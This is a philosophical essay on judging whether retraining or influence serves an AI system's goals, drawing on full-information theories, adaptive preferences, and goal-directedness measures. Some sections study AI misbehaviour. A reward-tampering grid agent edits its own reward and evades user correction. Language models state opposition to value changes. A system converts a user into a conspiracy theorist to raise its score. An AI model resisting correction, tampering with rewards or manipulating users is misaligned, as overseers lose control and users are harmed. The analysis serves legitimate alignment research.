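The rules for reading the attitude table used every score as it stood, but a score can rest on a mistake. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She would be unhappy if she got what she wants. Similarly, the coding assistant could have given customer service (S) a low score of 2 because it is wrong about what the job involves. The score would then apply to the job as the assistant imagines it, not to the actual job.

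### Correcting a belief and changing a preference

Suppose customer service has a technical desk, which repairs customers' programs, and a complaints desk. The present assistant gives the technical desk a utility of 10 and the complaints desk 0. It believes it has a 20% chance of getting the technical desk, so its score for S is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. In fact the developer will choose the desk by tossing a coin, so the chance is 50%.

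| | Technical desk | Complaints desk | Chance of technical desk | Score for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present assistant, mistaken** | 10 | 0 | 20% | 2 |
| **Present assistant, corrected** | 10 | 0 | 50% | 5 |
| **Retrained assistant** | 6 | 10 | 50% | 8 |

Correcting the belief raises the score from 2 to 5 without changing how the assistant values each desk. Retraining raises it to 8 by reversing which desk the assistant prefers, though neither version of the assistant is wrong about the facts. An assessor who knows the utilities of the two desks can calculate the first change without asking what a better-informed assistant would say.

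Sobel imagines that he would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. He needn't have any false belief about pineapple, but tasting it would give him a preference he now lacks. An assistant that has never dealt with an angry customer might likewise have no score for the complaints desk to use in the calculation. The assessor then has to ask what the assistant would come to prefer if it knew what the work was like.

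### Railton's ideal adviser

Full-information theories hold that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved version, A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no errors in reasoning about how to achieve ends. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. The answers rank the options as better or worse for A.

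Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, but would still want him to drink them. Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, and that Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts. He adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state, happens to want clear liquids, and recovers, so his wants matched his interests whether or not he knew why.

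The theory doesn't guarantee that the adviser's wishes are admirable. Railton accepts that some people may be "put together" so that their good includes things others find repulsive, and he doesn't assume that everyone has the same basic interests. A better-informed AI system could likewise judge more accurately how to achieve a harmful goal.

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who grounds a person's good in their desires should correct those desires. In his analogy, as Sobel reports it, we keep a watch's battery charged because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, no reading could be wrong and the battery wouldn't matter. Sobel replies that information gives the person a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who wants to find their favourite ice cream should clear their palate between flavours, so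 that they respond to the ice cream and not to lingering toothpaste. The reply applies well to an AI system's goals, because an assessor wants to know how the system ranks the outcome that would actually occur, and its response to a mistaken picture of that outcome is poor evidence of how it ranks the real one.

### The conditional fallacy

Railton asks what A+ would want for A, rather than what A+ wants for itself. The second question is simpler, but A+ already knows everything and so has no desire to learn more. If A+'s desires for itself were the standard, learning would be worthless to A, who may badly need it.

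This is an instance of the conditional fallacy. Shope's *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978) describes the fallacy and traces it through several theories, including John Rawls's definition of "good". Roughly, a theory commits it by defining what is true of something now as what would be true under a certain supposition, when the supposition, if true, would change that thing. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), presents Railton's appeal to A's own position as his attempt to avoid the fallacy.

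The coding assistant sometimes makes mistakes, so automated tests serve its goal of producing working programs. A version with full information would already know whether each program worked, so it would rank tests near the bottom for its own work. Asking what it would want the ordinary, fallible assistant to have avoids this problem, because it would then rank tests near the top. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* attributes the same precaution to Sobel, who asks what the ideal version would advise because, he warns, reasons a person has because they are not ideal can "get lost or altered".

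The advice question helps, but Railton doesn't claim it removes the difficulty. A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside its own desires when it imagines being A. He treats this as a problem of measurement, not a reason for scepticism, since even asking people about their preferences tends to affect the preferences they express. He calls for a "perturbation theory", an account of how much informing someone disturbs what we are trying to observe, but no such account exists for language models.

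### Whether one adviser can know every option

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. The writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. It starts from the idea that living a life may reveal things about it that no description can supply. An adviser who hasn't lived each of the possible lives therefore lacks some of the information. An adviser who has lived them must have done so in one of two ways:

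- One after another, remembering each. The memories of earlier lives then affect the later ones, so the adviser doesn't experience a later life as the subject would. Someone who remembers a hundred other careers can't find out what it is like to have known only one.
- With amnesia between lives. Each life is then fresh, but the judgements the adviser forms in different lives may conflict, and something has to decide between them.

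Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), reviewing it, explains her point with ice cream. A single person can try both liquorice and peach and compare them, because choosing between flavours doesn't change one's tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" does, and normal people have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled character from which to prefer one.

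Part of this is easier with software, because a developer could start two copies of the assistant from the same state and have one work on research code for a month while the other handles complaints. Each copy would then have the fresh experience that the amnesia version requires. But the copies might disagree, and a third copy that read both their records would have only descriptions of the two experiences, so the developer would have better evidence but still no neutral judge.

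Rosati's other objection would apply even if a perfect adviser were possible. What is good for a person must connect with what they care about, and the adviser may care about different things. Norlin describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her adviser must have empathy, which she herself may lack. If so, she may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about the cravings of an imaginary self who loves it.

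For goals, this objection seems to me to need an answer more urgently than it does for welfare.

A theory of welfare can claim that the empathetic adviser sees what would be good for her. But if the assistant cares only about working programs, and an informed version of it has come to care about customers' feelings, the informed version's ranking reflects different goals from the assistant's.

Several replies weaken these objections. Norlin notes that Rosati doesn't prove the perfect adviser impossible, and that her arguments only target theories that require knowledge of everything about the options. A theory that instead required knowledge of everything the person is capable of knowing might survive them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to Rosati's worry that people can hold personal ideals at odds with their current motives. He counts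 those ideals as part of the motivational system that the theory idealises.

Gwern rejects the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. If we treat lives as computer programs, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly judge every one of them, and requiring infallibility would defeat any ethical theory. If the adviser is allowed to err, incomplete knowledge and occasional contradictions are tolerable. A commenter on the essay adds that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may simply be incomparable. Other comparisons are still easy, and another commenter readily ranks a day with a good book above a day of being beaten up by baboons.

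### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind in AI safety concerns people's preferences. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up closer together. The system would work out ("extrapolate") those wishes and rely on them where they agree ("cohere").

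Gwern points out that Yudkowsky's proposal closely resembles the full-information theories, so Sobel's criticisms may apply to it too. A commenter in the same discussion sees a difference in purpose, in that Yudkowsky would consult improved versions of people to find out which ethical theory to use, whereas a full-information theory is already an ethical theory and uses improved versions of people to judge how good a life is.

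The proposal is appealing partly because it sounds like something a computer could approximate. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes the steps: give the decision process more true information, run it for longer, let it know more about itself, and perhaps let it choose some changes to itself. More information can correct the system's beliefs, but letting it change itself also allows its preferences to change, so how far to go is a substantive choice. *On the limits of idealized values* questions whether idealised attitudes can provide an authoritative standard.

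### Whether informed versions would agree

If full information brought the present and retrained assistants into agreement, an assessor wouldn't have to choose between them. Bykvist finds that this solution works only for one class of preferences. What a person would want with all the facts and no errors of reasoning still depends on their psychological make-up, which the choices at issue alter. In the example, the present assistant, even when corrected, still rates research code above customer service by 6 to 5, while the retrained one rates customer service higher by 8 to 3.

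Perhaps the present assistant also needs to know that it would prefer customer service once it was doing that work. Bykvist discusses a bachelor who favours marriage but learns that he wouldn't favour it if he were married. The bachelor may then lose interest, which happens if he wants to be married only on the condition that he would still want it then. Bykvist guesses that many people now see marriage this way.

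A bachelor who considers marriage sacred, by contrast, thinks it has a value that doesn't depend on whether he would go on favouring it, so learning about his future attitude gives him no reason to change his mind. Bykvist considers this characteristic of personal ideals, including the wish for future honesty that supported the fixed-actual rule.

The assistant could be like either bachelor. If it objects to the complaints desk only on condition that it would still object while working there, it will drop the objection once it learns about the retraining. If it wants programs to work regardless of what its successor wants, learning that the successor will put complaints first may strengthen its objection. An assessor can test which is the case by explicitly describing the change in preferences to the present assistant and checking whether its ranking changes.

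One could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those of someone who knows all the facts about value and cares only about what is objectively desirable. Bykvist objects that the preferences are then redundant, since objective desirability alone determines the answer. This is an even bigger problem for an assessor, because the result would no longer depend on the system's own goals.

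Idealisation therefore replaces each row of the attitude table with an informed version of that row, rather than adding a single authoritative one. If the informed rows disagree, the assessor still has to choose a rule for combining them or selecting one.

### What idealisation could mean for a language model

A developer could try to inform a language model by putting facts in its prompt, letting it reason for longer before it answers, or training it further on accurate descriptions of the new situation. Each method can do more than correct the model's beliefs. A prompt's wording may sway the model, long reasoning may lead it to a conclusion that another run would not reach, and further training can change its preferences directly. A developer could at least try to meet a modest standard like the one Norlin suggests, which is limited to what the system can take in.

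Railton, writing about people, suggests that we often know how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires, and that we might build up to full information through a series of such changes. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls "a big 'if'". A developer can test this condition on a language model by giving it the same facts in many different orders, each time in a fresh conversation. If the model's final rankings differ, the assessor has no single informed preference to use.

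There is little direct experimental evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether models' values hold after reflection, argument or added information. If a model changes its answer when someone argues with it, that doesn't show whether its values held, because the model may have learnt something, given way to pressure or acquired a new preference.

An experiment with the two desks could show whether information corrects the assistant's beliefs or changes what it cares about. The researchers would first measure the assistant's scores for each desk, described in full, and for customer service as a whole. They would then tell one group of fresh copies the true odds of getting each desk, give a second group an irrelevant text of the same length, and give a third a one-sided argument for customer service with no new facts. If the information only corrects a belief, the first group's score for customer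 service should rise from 2 to about 5 while its scores for the desks stay at 10 and 0. A change in the desk scores would suggest that the text had changed what the assistant cares about, and changes in the other two groups' scores would show how much of the effect had nothing to do with information.

Without results of that kind, an assessor who knows how the system ranks the detailed outcomes does better to correct the system's beliefs by calculation than to rely on the answers it gives after being informed. If the system has no ranking of those outcomes, asking an informed version may be the only option. The assessor should then report which facts they supplied, in what order, and how much the answers varied.

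## When the new situation changes the system's preferences

The bottom row of the attitude table shows the scores the coding assistant would give after its developer retrained it for customer service. The row depends on two assumptions, either of which can be false: that retraining would change the assistant's preferences, and that only one set of new preferences could result. Even if both are true, a developer who controls the retraining can decide what the row contains.

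### One conditional goal or two sets of preferences

A factory system that makes paperclips while steel is cheap and staples once steel is expensive may have had the same goal throughout, just as people want umbrellas only when it rains without their values changing. But the price of steel might also change the system's goal, and its output would be the same in both cases.

The two cases differ in how the system, while steel is still cheap, ranks what will happen later. These invented scores show the difference:

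| | Paperclips made once steel is expensive | Staples made once steel is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional goal, while steel is cheap** | 0 | 10 |
| **Conditional goal, once steel is expensive** | 0 | 10 |
| **Changed preferences, while steel is cheap** | 10 | 0 |
| **Changed preferences, once steel is expensive** | 0 | 10 |

A system with the conditional goal already prefers staples for when steel is expensive, so it would give up nothing now to prevent the switch. A system whose preferences will change expects to end up making staples, which it now scores at 0, instead of paperclips, which it scores at 10. It would give up anything it scores below 10 to prevent that. An assessor can therefore distinguish the two while steel is cheap by offering the system a way to commit itself to paperclips that requires such a sacrifice, and seeing whether it accepts.

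The offer has to be about the switch, not the price of steel. A system with a conditional goal might pay to keep steel cheap because it prefers paperclips when steel is cheap to staples when steel is expensive. That would only show that it prefers one circumstance to the other.

Suppose an assessor sees the assistant repair code in one job and calm angry customers in another. The assistant may want to solve the problems of whoever it works for. If so, it wouldn't give up any of its computing time to stop its successor from putting customers first, but it would if it wanted working programs whatever its job was.

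The test can mislead. A system might turn the offer down because it doesn't realise that a switch is coming, or because it has no preferences about what happens afterwards. It might also accept for an unrelated reason, such as that retraining would take it offline for a week. Some systems may defer to their later selves, like Bykvist's bachelor, who wants to be married only if he would still want that once married. Such a system would turn the offer down even though its preferences were going to change, but the assessor wouldn't have to choose between the two sets of preferences, because the system already defers to the later set.

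The word "my" can also make two goals look like one. Suppose the developer runs the research version and the customer-service version side by side, and each has the goal "help my users". When computing time is short, one would use it for the scientists and the other for the customers. For a single assistant facing a transfer, "my users" could mean the scientists or whoever it is serving at the time. The assistant would give something up to prevent the transfer only if the phrase means the scientists.

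A change of preference can be described as a conditional goal by listing the system's own preferences among the circumstances, but this doesn't settle which preferences to use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this approach for people whose preferences change in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They prove that once someone has decided how to score complete histories, a single fixed reward function can reproduce those scores. The function records everything that happens and gives no reward until the end, when the reward equals the score of the whole history. Because the scores must be chosen first, the function can't help anyone choose them. Similarly, we could write the assistant's two rows as one function of its job and its preferences and still not know whether customer service should count as 2 or 8.

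### How the assistant came to be in customer service

"The preferences the assistant would have in customer service" is ambiguous until we say how it got there. Armstrong distinguishes four ways to reason about how things would have been, using a juror as the example. A journalist blurts out in court that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he hadn't. The equivalent for the assistant is to suppose that it is in customer service today, although the developer's records show it working on research code with no retraining.

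A causal counterfactual changes one fact directly, cuts it off from its usual causes and keeps its effects. Here someone moves the assistant to customer service without the retraining that would normally come first, so it keeps its present preferences and customer service scores 2. But the score also depends on what the move causes. If the assistant goes on learning from its customers, the new job produces new preferences, and the score could rise to 8. The juror's problem is different, because if there was no brawl, something else must explain what the journalist and the judge said. A conspiracy to frame the accused would explain it, but then he would be innocent, which isn't what the judge meant.

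In an evidential counterfactual, the assessor treats the supposition as a discovery and also draws conclusions about its causes. Assistants in customer service have usually been trained for it, which suggests a score of 8. But the assessor must also account for the records showing no retraining, and may need a far-fetched explanation to reconcile the two. Perhaps a thief copied the assistant and trained it for a fraudulent call centre, in which case it might have preferences that no legitimate developer would have given it. Armstrong's juror has the same problem with the accused's gang tattoo. If everyone in the gang joined the brawl and the accused didn't, a mad tattooist who visits people in their sleep may have given the accused the tattoo.

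The closest-world approach drops the awkward observations and otherwise changes as little as possible. The juror imagines a trial with no tattoo and no outburst. The developer imagines an ordinary retraining and records that show it, which gives a score of 8. The approach needs a measure of how close two worlds are, and Armstrong doesn't supply one. A world in which the developer forgot to retrain the assistant might count as closer, and the score there would be 2.

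Armstrong's last approach, the closest model, is for suppositions that contradict too much of what someone knows. A juror who watched the accused plan the brawl can't easily imagine that he didn't plan it, but can ask how a juror who had never met him would reason. Similarly, an engineer who knows in detail why nobody would let customers use this assistant could ask what a person with only general knowledge of AI assistants would expect. The answer would describe a typical customer-service assistant, which may have little in common with this one.

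Armstrong concludes that the reason for asking can matter more than the supposition itself. A developer deciding whether to retrain the assistant wants to know the effect of a particular plan, with its own data and training method, so each plan needs its own row in the attitude table. A developer who may have to move the assistant too quickly to retrain it needs the causal version. An assessor who reports a score of 8 should therefore also report the route that leads to it.

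### Preferences made to fit

The own-situation rule was easy to exploit because a developer who can choose the route can also train the assistant to want whatever it will get.

We can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, asks whether the second way is legitimate. Changing the preference sometimes seems right. In one of Zinke's cases, a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star and singing lessons won't help, so her parents might try to interest her in painting or sport. In another, a couple can afford only one honeymoon and want to spend it together, but one wants the sea and the other the mountains. They can't both be satisfied unless at least one comes to want something else.

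Zinke then imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. A theory that counts only the amount of satisfaction implies that everyone should be plugged into it, which Zinke finds counterintuitive.

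People also have preferences about their preferences, and the teenager may want nobody to interfere with her dream. Zinke replies that one could change that higher-level preference first and then the dream. Likewise, a developer could train away the assistant's objection to being retrained before retraining it. This approach fails only for a preference that refers to itself, such as a wish that this very wish be left alone. Even then, Zinke notes, satisfying all the other preferences might outweigh frustrating that one.

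Zinke considers the principle of satisfying actual preferences first and changing them only if that is impossible. This would let the developer retrain the assistant if the scientists' project closed and there was no other coding work, but not just because customer service was more profitable. Zinke doubts that anyone who cares only about satisfying preferences can justify the principle, because the reasons for it seem to come from the value of autonomy, or of being the author of one's own preferences.

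The social theorist Jon Elster made a related problem well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" if it has changed in this way to fit what is available. Zinke mentions two ways to separate acceptable adaptation from the rest, asking whether the change was deliberate or unconscious and whether the person endorses it on reflection. The first is hard to apply to retraining because the developer, not the assistant, makes the change deliberately.

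*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* gives a stronger argument against counting manufactured preferences. It adapts a thought experiment by Arneson about a happily married philosopher who loves his friends and mountain biking. A pill would erase these attachments and leave him wanting only to read about science, and he would be even more satisfied over his lifetime. Suppose he would rather not take it. Forcing him to take it would frustrate desires he really has, while letting him refuse would not frustrate the desires the pill would have created, because they would never exist.

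The essay argues that the philosopher is not neglecting his future desires in the way people often do. Someone who neglects their old age will have an old person's desires anyway, but the philosopher will have the new desires only if he takes the pill.

The essay favours "preference-affecting" views, which hold that we have reason to satisfy preferences but not to create satisfied ones for their own sake. One version counts only preferences that exist now, and another counts only those that will exist whatever we choose. If only existing preferences count, the developer has no reason to retrain the assistant just because it would then score customer service at 8. But after retraining, the new preferences exist, and the same view gives the developer a reason not to reverse the change.

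These arguments are about what is good for someone or morally right, so they don't rule out satisfying a manufactured preference. If the retrained assistant really wants to answer complaints, answering them serves its goal. But it would be a mistake to present this as a success for the original assistant, which wanted working programs.

### All of a trained system's preferences come from training

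The developer trained the assistant to prefer research code, so its present preferences are manufactured too. The objection to manufactured preferences seems to assume that the present ones are authentic. If a preference doesn't count because a developer produced it, neither row of the attitude table counts, and there is nothing left to judge by.

Developers can shape a system's preferences deliberately. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. According to the document, this content directly shapes how Claude behaves. Anthropic explains that Claude also uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, which can then help train later versions to become the kind of entity the document describes. One version's judgements can therefore influence the next version's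 preferences. The constitution also lists several Claude models as authors.

If a model trained in this way said it approved of the values it was given, that would be weak evidence that they are the right ones for it, since a model that had successfully learnt them would probably approve. Disapproval would be more informative, provided the model wasn't just trying to seem independent.

All the preferences come from training, so an assessor needs another way to distinguish them. One way is to check whether the developer created a preference to secure the verdict now in question. The assistant's liking for research code came before the plan to move the assistant to customer service, but its liking for customer service would result from that plan. The second preference would still be real, but the developer couldn't cite it as an independent reason for the move.

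It also matters whether the retrained assistant's score still responds to what the job is like. If customers became abusive or the assistant could no longer solve their problems, an ordinary preference for customer service would weaken. The product of Zinke's machine would adore the worse job as much as the better one. Because its satisfaction would be guaranteed in advance, an assessor could learn nothing about the situation from it.

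The present assistant's view of the change also matters, if the assistant has been given an accurate description. Training produced that view too, but the developer was training the assistant to write research code, not to accept a move to customer service. Its consent therefore counts for more than that of a version already trained to want the move.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses a similar problem with human feedback, where people's moral judgements change over time and developers have to decide which ones an AI system should follow. The paper distinguishes "legitimate" changes from those that developers might want to ignore, and argues that developers need to understand what caused a change to tell which kind it is. A judgement that someone reached after considering all the information has a better claim to be followed than one they reached without considering it all. For a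 retrained model, this means that an assessor needs to know what was in the training data and why the developer put it there, as well as the scores from before and after retraining.

### Agents that can change their own reward function

Reinforcement learning researchers can study such changes with an explicit formula. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards it for rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

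A standard agent tries to maximise the total reward it receives, under whichever reward function is in force at the time. Its best plan is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. The agent's own ranking hasn't changed, because its goal was always to get as much reward as possible. That goal is conditional, and the agent would give up some reward to bring about the switch.

An alternative that Everitt and colleagues trace to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber is to have the agent judge all future states by its current reward function. If R(s; θ) is the reward for state s under function θ, and the agent is choosing at time k, the two agents add up different quantities over future times t:

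- Standard agent: R(sₜ; θₜ), which uses the function in force at each time
- Current-reward agent: R(sₜ; θₖ), which uses the function in force when it chooses

The standard agent's sum resembles the own-situation rule, and the current-reward agent's sum resembles the fixed-actual rule. Judging by the current reward function removes the agent's reason to make its future rewards easier to earn, but it can give the agent a reason to protect that function if it foresees that a different one would change its later choices. In the grid, such an agent avoids both the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks.

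Everitt and colleagues also describe a current-reward agent that ignores this effect and plans as if it would follow its current reward function forever. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended. When choosing, it scores outcomes just as the protective agent does, and differs only in what it assumes about its own future choices.

This is a serious problem for the test of what a system would give up. The agent that ignores the effect would give up nothing to keep its reward function, even though the correction defeats its current goal. An assessor who took its cooperation as a sign that the change served that goal would be wrong. The assessor should instead work out what would happen after the change and score that outcome by the current reward function.

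Even the protective agent's behaviour depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumptions that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices, that it carries no information about how the world works, and that it scores states of the world, not future reward functions. The first assumption fails if other agents can inspect the function. An agent might then change its preferences to convince the others that it will cooperate, because doing so serves its old ones. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger language models were more opposed to having their values changed, judging by their stated preferences, but this doesn't show that they would act to prevent the change.

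Two other designs avoid treating a correction as a change of goal. In the first, the agent tries to maximise the reward function the user intended and treats the user's corrections as evidence about that function. It visits the user as soon as it can, provided it regards the user as reliable. A correction changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal, as when the assistant learns the true odds of getting the technical desk.

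In the second, the agent follows the reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, which would have produced a function that rewards diamonds. The agent can't gain by tampering with its actual function, because its score depends on the hypothetical one. But it may ignore a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

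We could try to deal with manufactured preferences in the same way, by asking what a system would have wanted if nobody had tried to influence it. If the assistant doesn't learn on the job, this gives the same answer as the fixed-actual rule, because its preferences stay as they are when the developer leaves it alone. The approach makes some sense for people, whose preferences develop without anyone planning it.

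### Goals that refer to other people's preferences

Some systems may have a fixed goal of satisfying wishes that can change. For example, an AI system might want to satisfy its user and be able to influence what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues model this with a man called Bob. In each round, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next round, or does nothing, which returns him to his original outlook.

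As he originally is, Bob scores a round of inaction at 10 and a round of conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. "Satisfying Bob" could mean any of eight things that Carroll and colleagues compare. If he starts with his original outlook and there are three rounds, their numbers give these totals:

| What counts as satisfying Bob | Never show | Always show | System's choice |
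|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time:** score each round by Bob's outlook in that round | 30 | 100 | Show |
| **Final:** score every round by the outlook he ends up with | 30 | 300 | Show |
| **Initial:** score every round by the outlook he started with | 30 | −300 | Don't show |
| **Natural shifts:** score each round by the outlook he would have had without the system's influence | 30 | −300 | Don't show |
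| **Constrained real-time:** use real-time scores, but forbid any influence on his outlook | 30 | Forbidden | Don't show |
| **Myopic:** consider only the current round (first round shown) | 10 | −100 | Don't show |
| **Privileged:** score every round by one outlook chosen as correct | 30 (original) or −300 (converted) | −300 (original) or 300 (converted) | Depends on the outlook chosen |
| **Unambiguous improvement:** act only if neither outlook scores the result below inaction | 30 (original), −300 (converted) | −300 (original), 300 (converted) | Don't show |

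The real-time total for always showing is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Bob hates the first round, but his new outlook makes the total positive by the third. If the final outlook counts, converting him scores better even when there is only one round, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion. Both methods count satisfaction that was manufactured by changing Bob's outlook.

Using Bob's initial outlook prevents this, but only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. Even if he recovered by chance and wanted the system to stop, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in", and give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start of treatment and then encourages the unhealthy thought patterns the patient endorsed then.

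Judging by initial preferences doesn't always preserve them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry, which would change his preferences, and would keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

The myopic system leaves Bob alone because converting him lowers its score in the first round. It would behave worse if influencing him raised its score immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a good response at first but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that looks only one round ahead serves it anyway, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. But a longer horizon also gives a system more time to benefit from changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a person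 can switch irreversibly from one set of preferences to another, and the long-run average real-time score is higher after the switch, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch. Therefore, no single planning horizon avoids every kind of influence.

The strictest options are to forbid all influence or to require an improvement by both outlooks. These protect Bob, but they also rule out changes that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues show this with a different example that uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Both strict options would prevent the nudge, so she would stay inactive.

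Many people would say that the trainer may nudge Diana but the system shouldn't convert Bob. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula based only on the scores and how they change can give both verdicts. Carroll and colleagues accept that this description of the cases is incomplete, but doubt that more careful measurement could capture everything relevant in the scores. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that we know exactly how each person's preferences change. Real cases are harder because we don't know this.

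*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that AI agents could acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable. It also warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent experiences through which values change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want.

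*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes treating people's preferences as evidence of their underlying values, not as the target. Suppose a system aimed to serve those values, and Bob valued knowing the truth. Turning him into a conspiracy theorist would change what he asked for without serving what he valued. But if the system could change his underlying values too, we would again have to ask whether the old or the new ones counted.

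To judge whether converting Bob would serve the system's goal, an assessor has to find out which meaning of "satisfy Bob" the system follows. Even years of faithful service may not show this, because the choice of meaning may not affect what the system does until it can change Bob's mind. As long as his outlook stays the same whatever the system does, scoring by his real-time, final, initial or natural preferences gives identical totals, and a ban on influencing him rules out nothing.

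## Inferring goals from behaviour

The previous sections took the scores in the attitude table as known. In practice, an assessor must infer the coding assistant's ranking of outcomes from a record of what it did, which makes sense only if the assistant has goals.

### Whether there is a goal to infer

On a dispositional view, having a goal depends partly on what a system would do in circumstances that never arise. Suppose two assistants have each repaired a hundred programs by running the same script. If the script had failed, the first would have tried something else and the second would have stopped. Their records are identical, but on this view only the first has the goal of producing working programs.

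Some dispositions are hard to observe. A system's instructions might be in an encrypted file that it needs years to decode. Until it finishes, nothing it would do in ordinary circumstances depends on the file's contents, so it seems more natural to say that it will acquire the goal in the file than that it already has it. A faulty connection could also stop a preference from ever influencing a system's actions, and then no record of the system's choices would reveal the preference.

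MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to put a number on how goal-directed a system is. They build on Dennett's intentional stance by testing how well a posited goal predicts behaviour. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The method has four steps:

1. Propose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
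2. Work out how a mouse with that utility function would behave at each level of competence. At each level, assume the most random behaviour that achieves the required average utility.
3. Find the level that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Measure how much better this prediction is than chance, using the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction assigns that a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin-toss prediction has an average of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

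The score doesn't change if we rescale the utilities, but it depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that had to reach a target area in a small grid. As they enlarged the area, the score for the best possible behaviour fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying.

Two results should make an assessor careful. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure detects a consistent relation to the cheese regardless of direction. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. They also prove that if the assistant can affect the scientists' results only through the programs it writes, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the programs as towards the results, so its behaviour may not show which it ultimately pursues.

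The score also depends on which outcomes the assessor considers. If the utility functions are flexible enough, any predictable system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations observed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals might be those that still predict its behaviour when conditions change, but they leave this to future work.

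### Objections to measuring goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. In one of their cases, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in this maze a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed towards cheese. This is only a weak objection if we treat the score as measuring evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese, because behaviour in a maze without cheese provides no such evidence.

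Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. All these goals fit the same runs through the maze, but a new situation, such as one with plenty of bread and no cheese, could serve some of them and not others. Further experiments can distinguish some of these goals, but the goal can always be described in more detail than the experiments have tested.

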